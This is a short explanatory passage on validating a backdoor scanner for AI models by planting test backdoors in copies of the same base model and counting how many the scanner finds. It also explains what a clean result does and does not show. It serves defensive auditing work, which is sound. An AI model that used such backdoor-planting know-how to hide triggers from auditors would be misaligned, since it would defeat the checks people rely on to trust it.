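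An auditor can make a negative result more informative by planting test backdoors in copies of the same base model and running the scanner on them. The test backdoors need the kinds of trigger and payload that would matter in use. If the scanner finds all of 59 independent test backdoors, its miss rate for backdoors of that kind is probably below 5%. A clean result is only weak evidence that the suspect model has no backdoor if the scanner finds just half of them.
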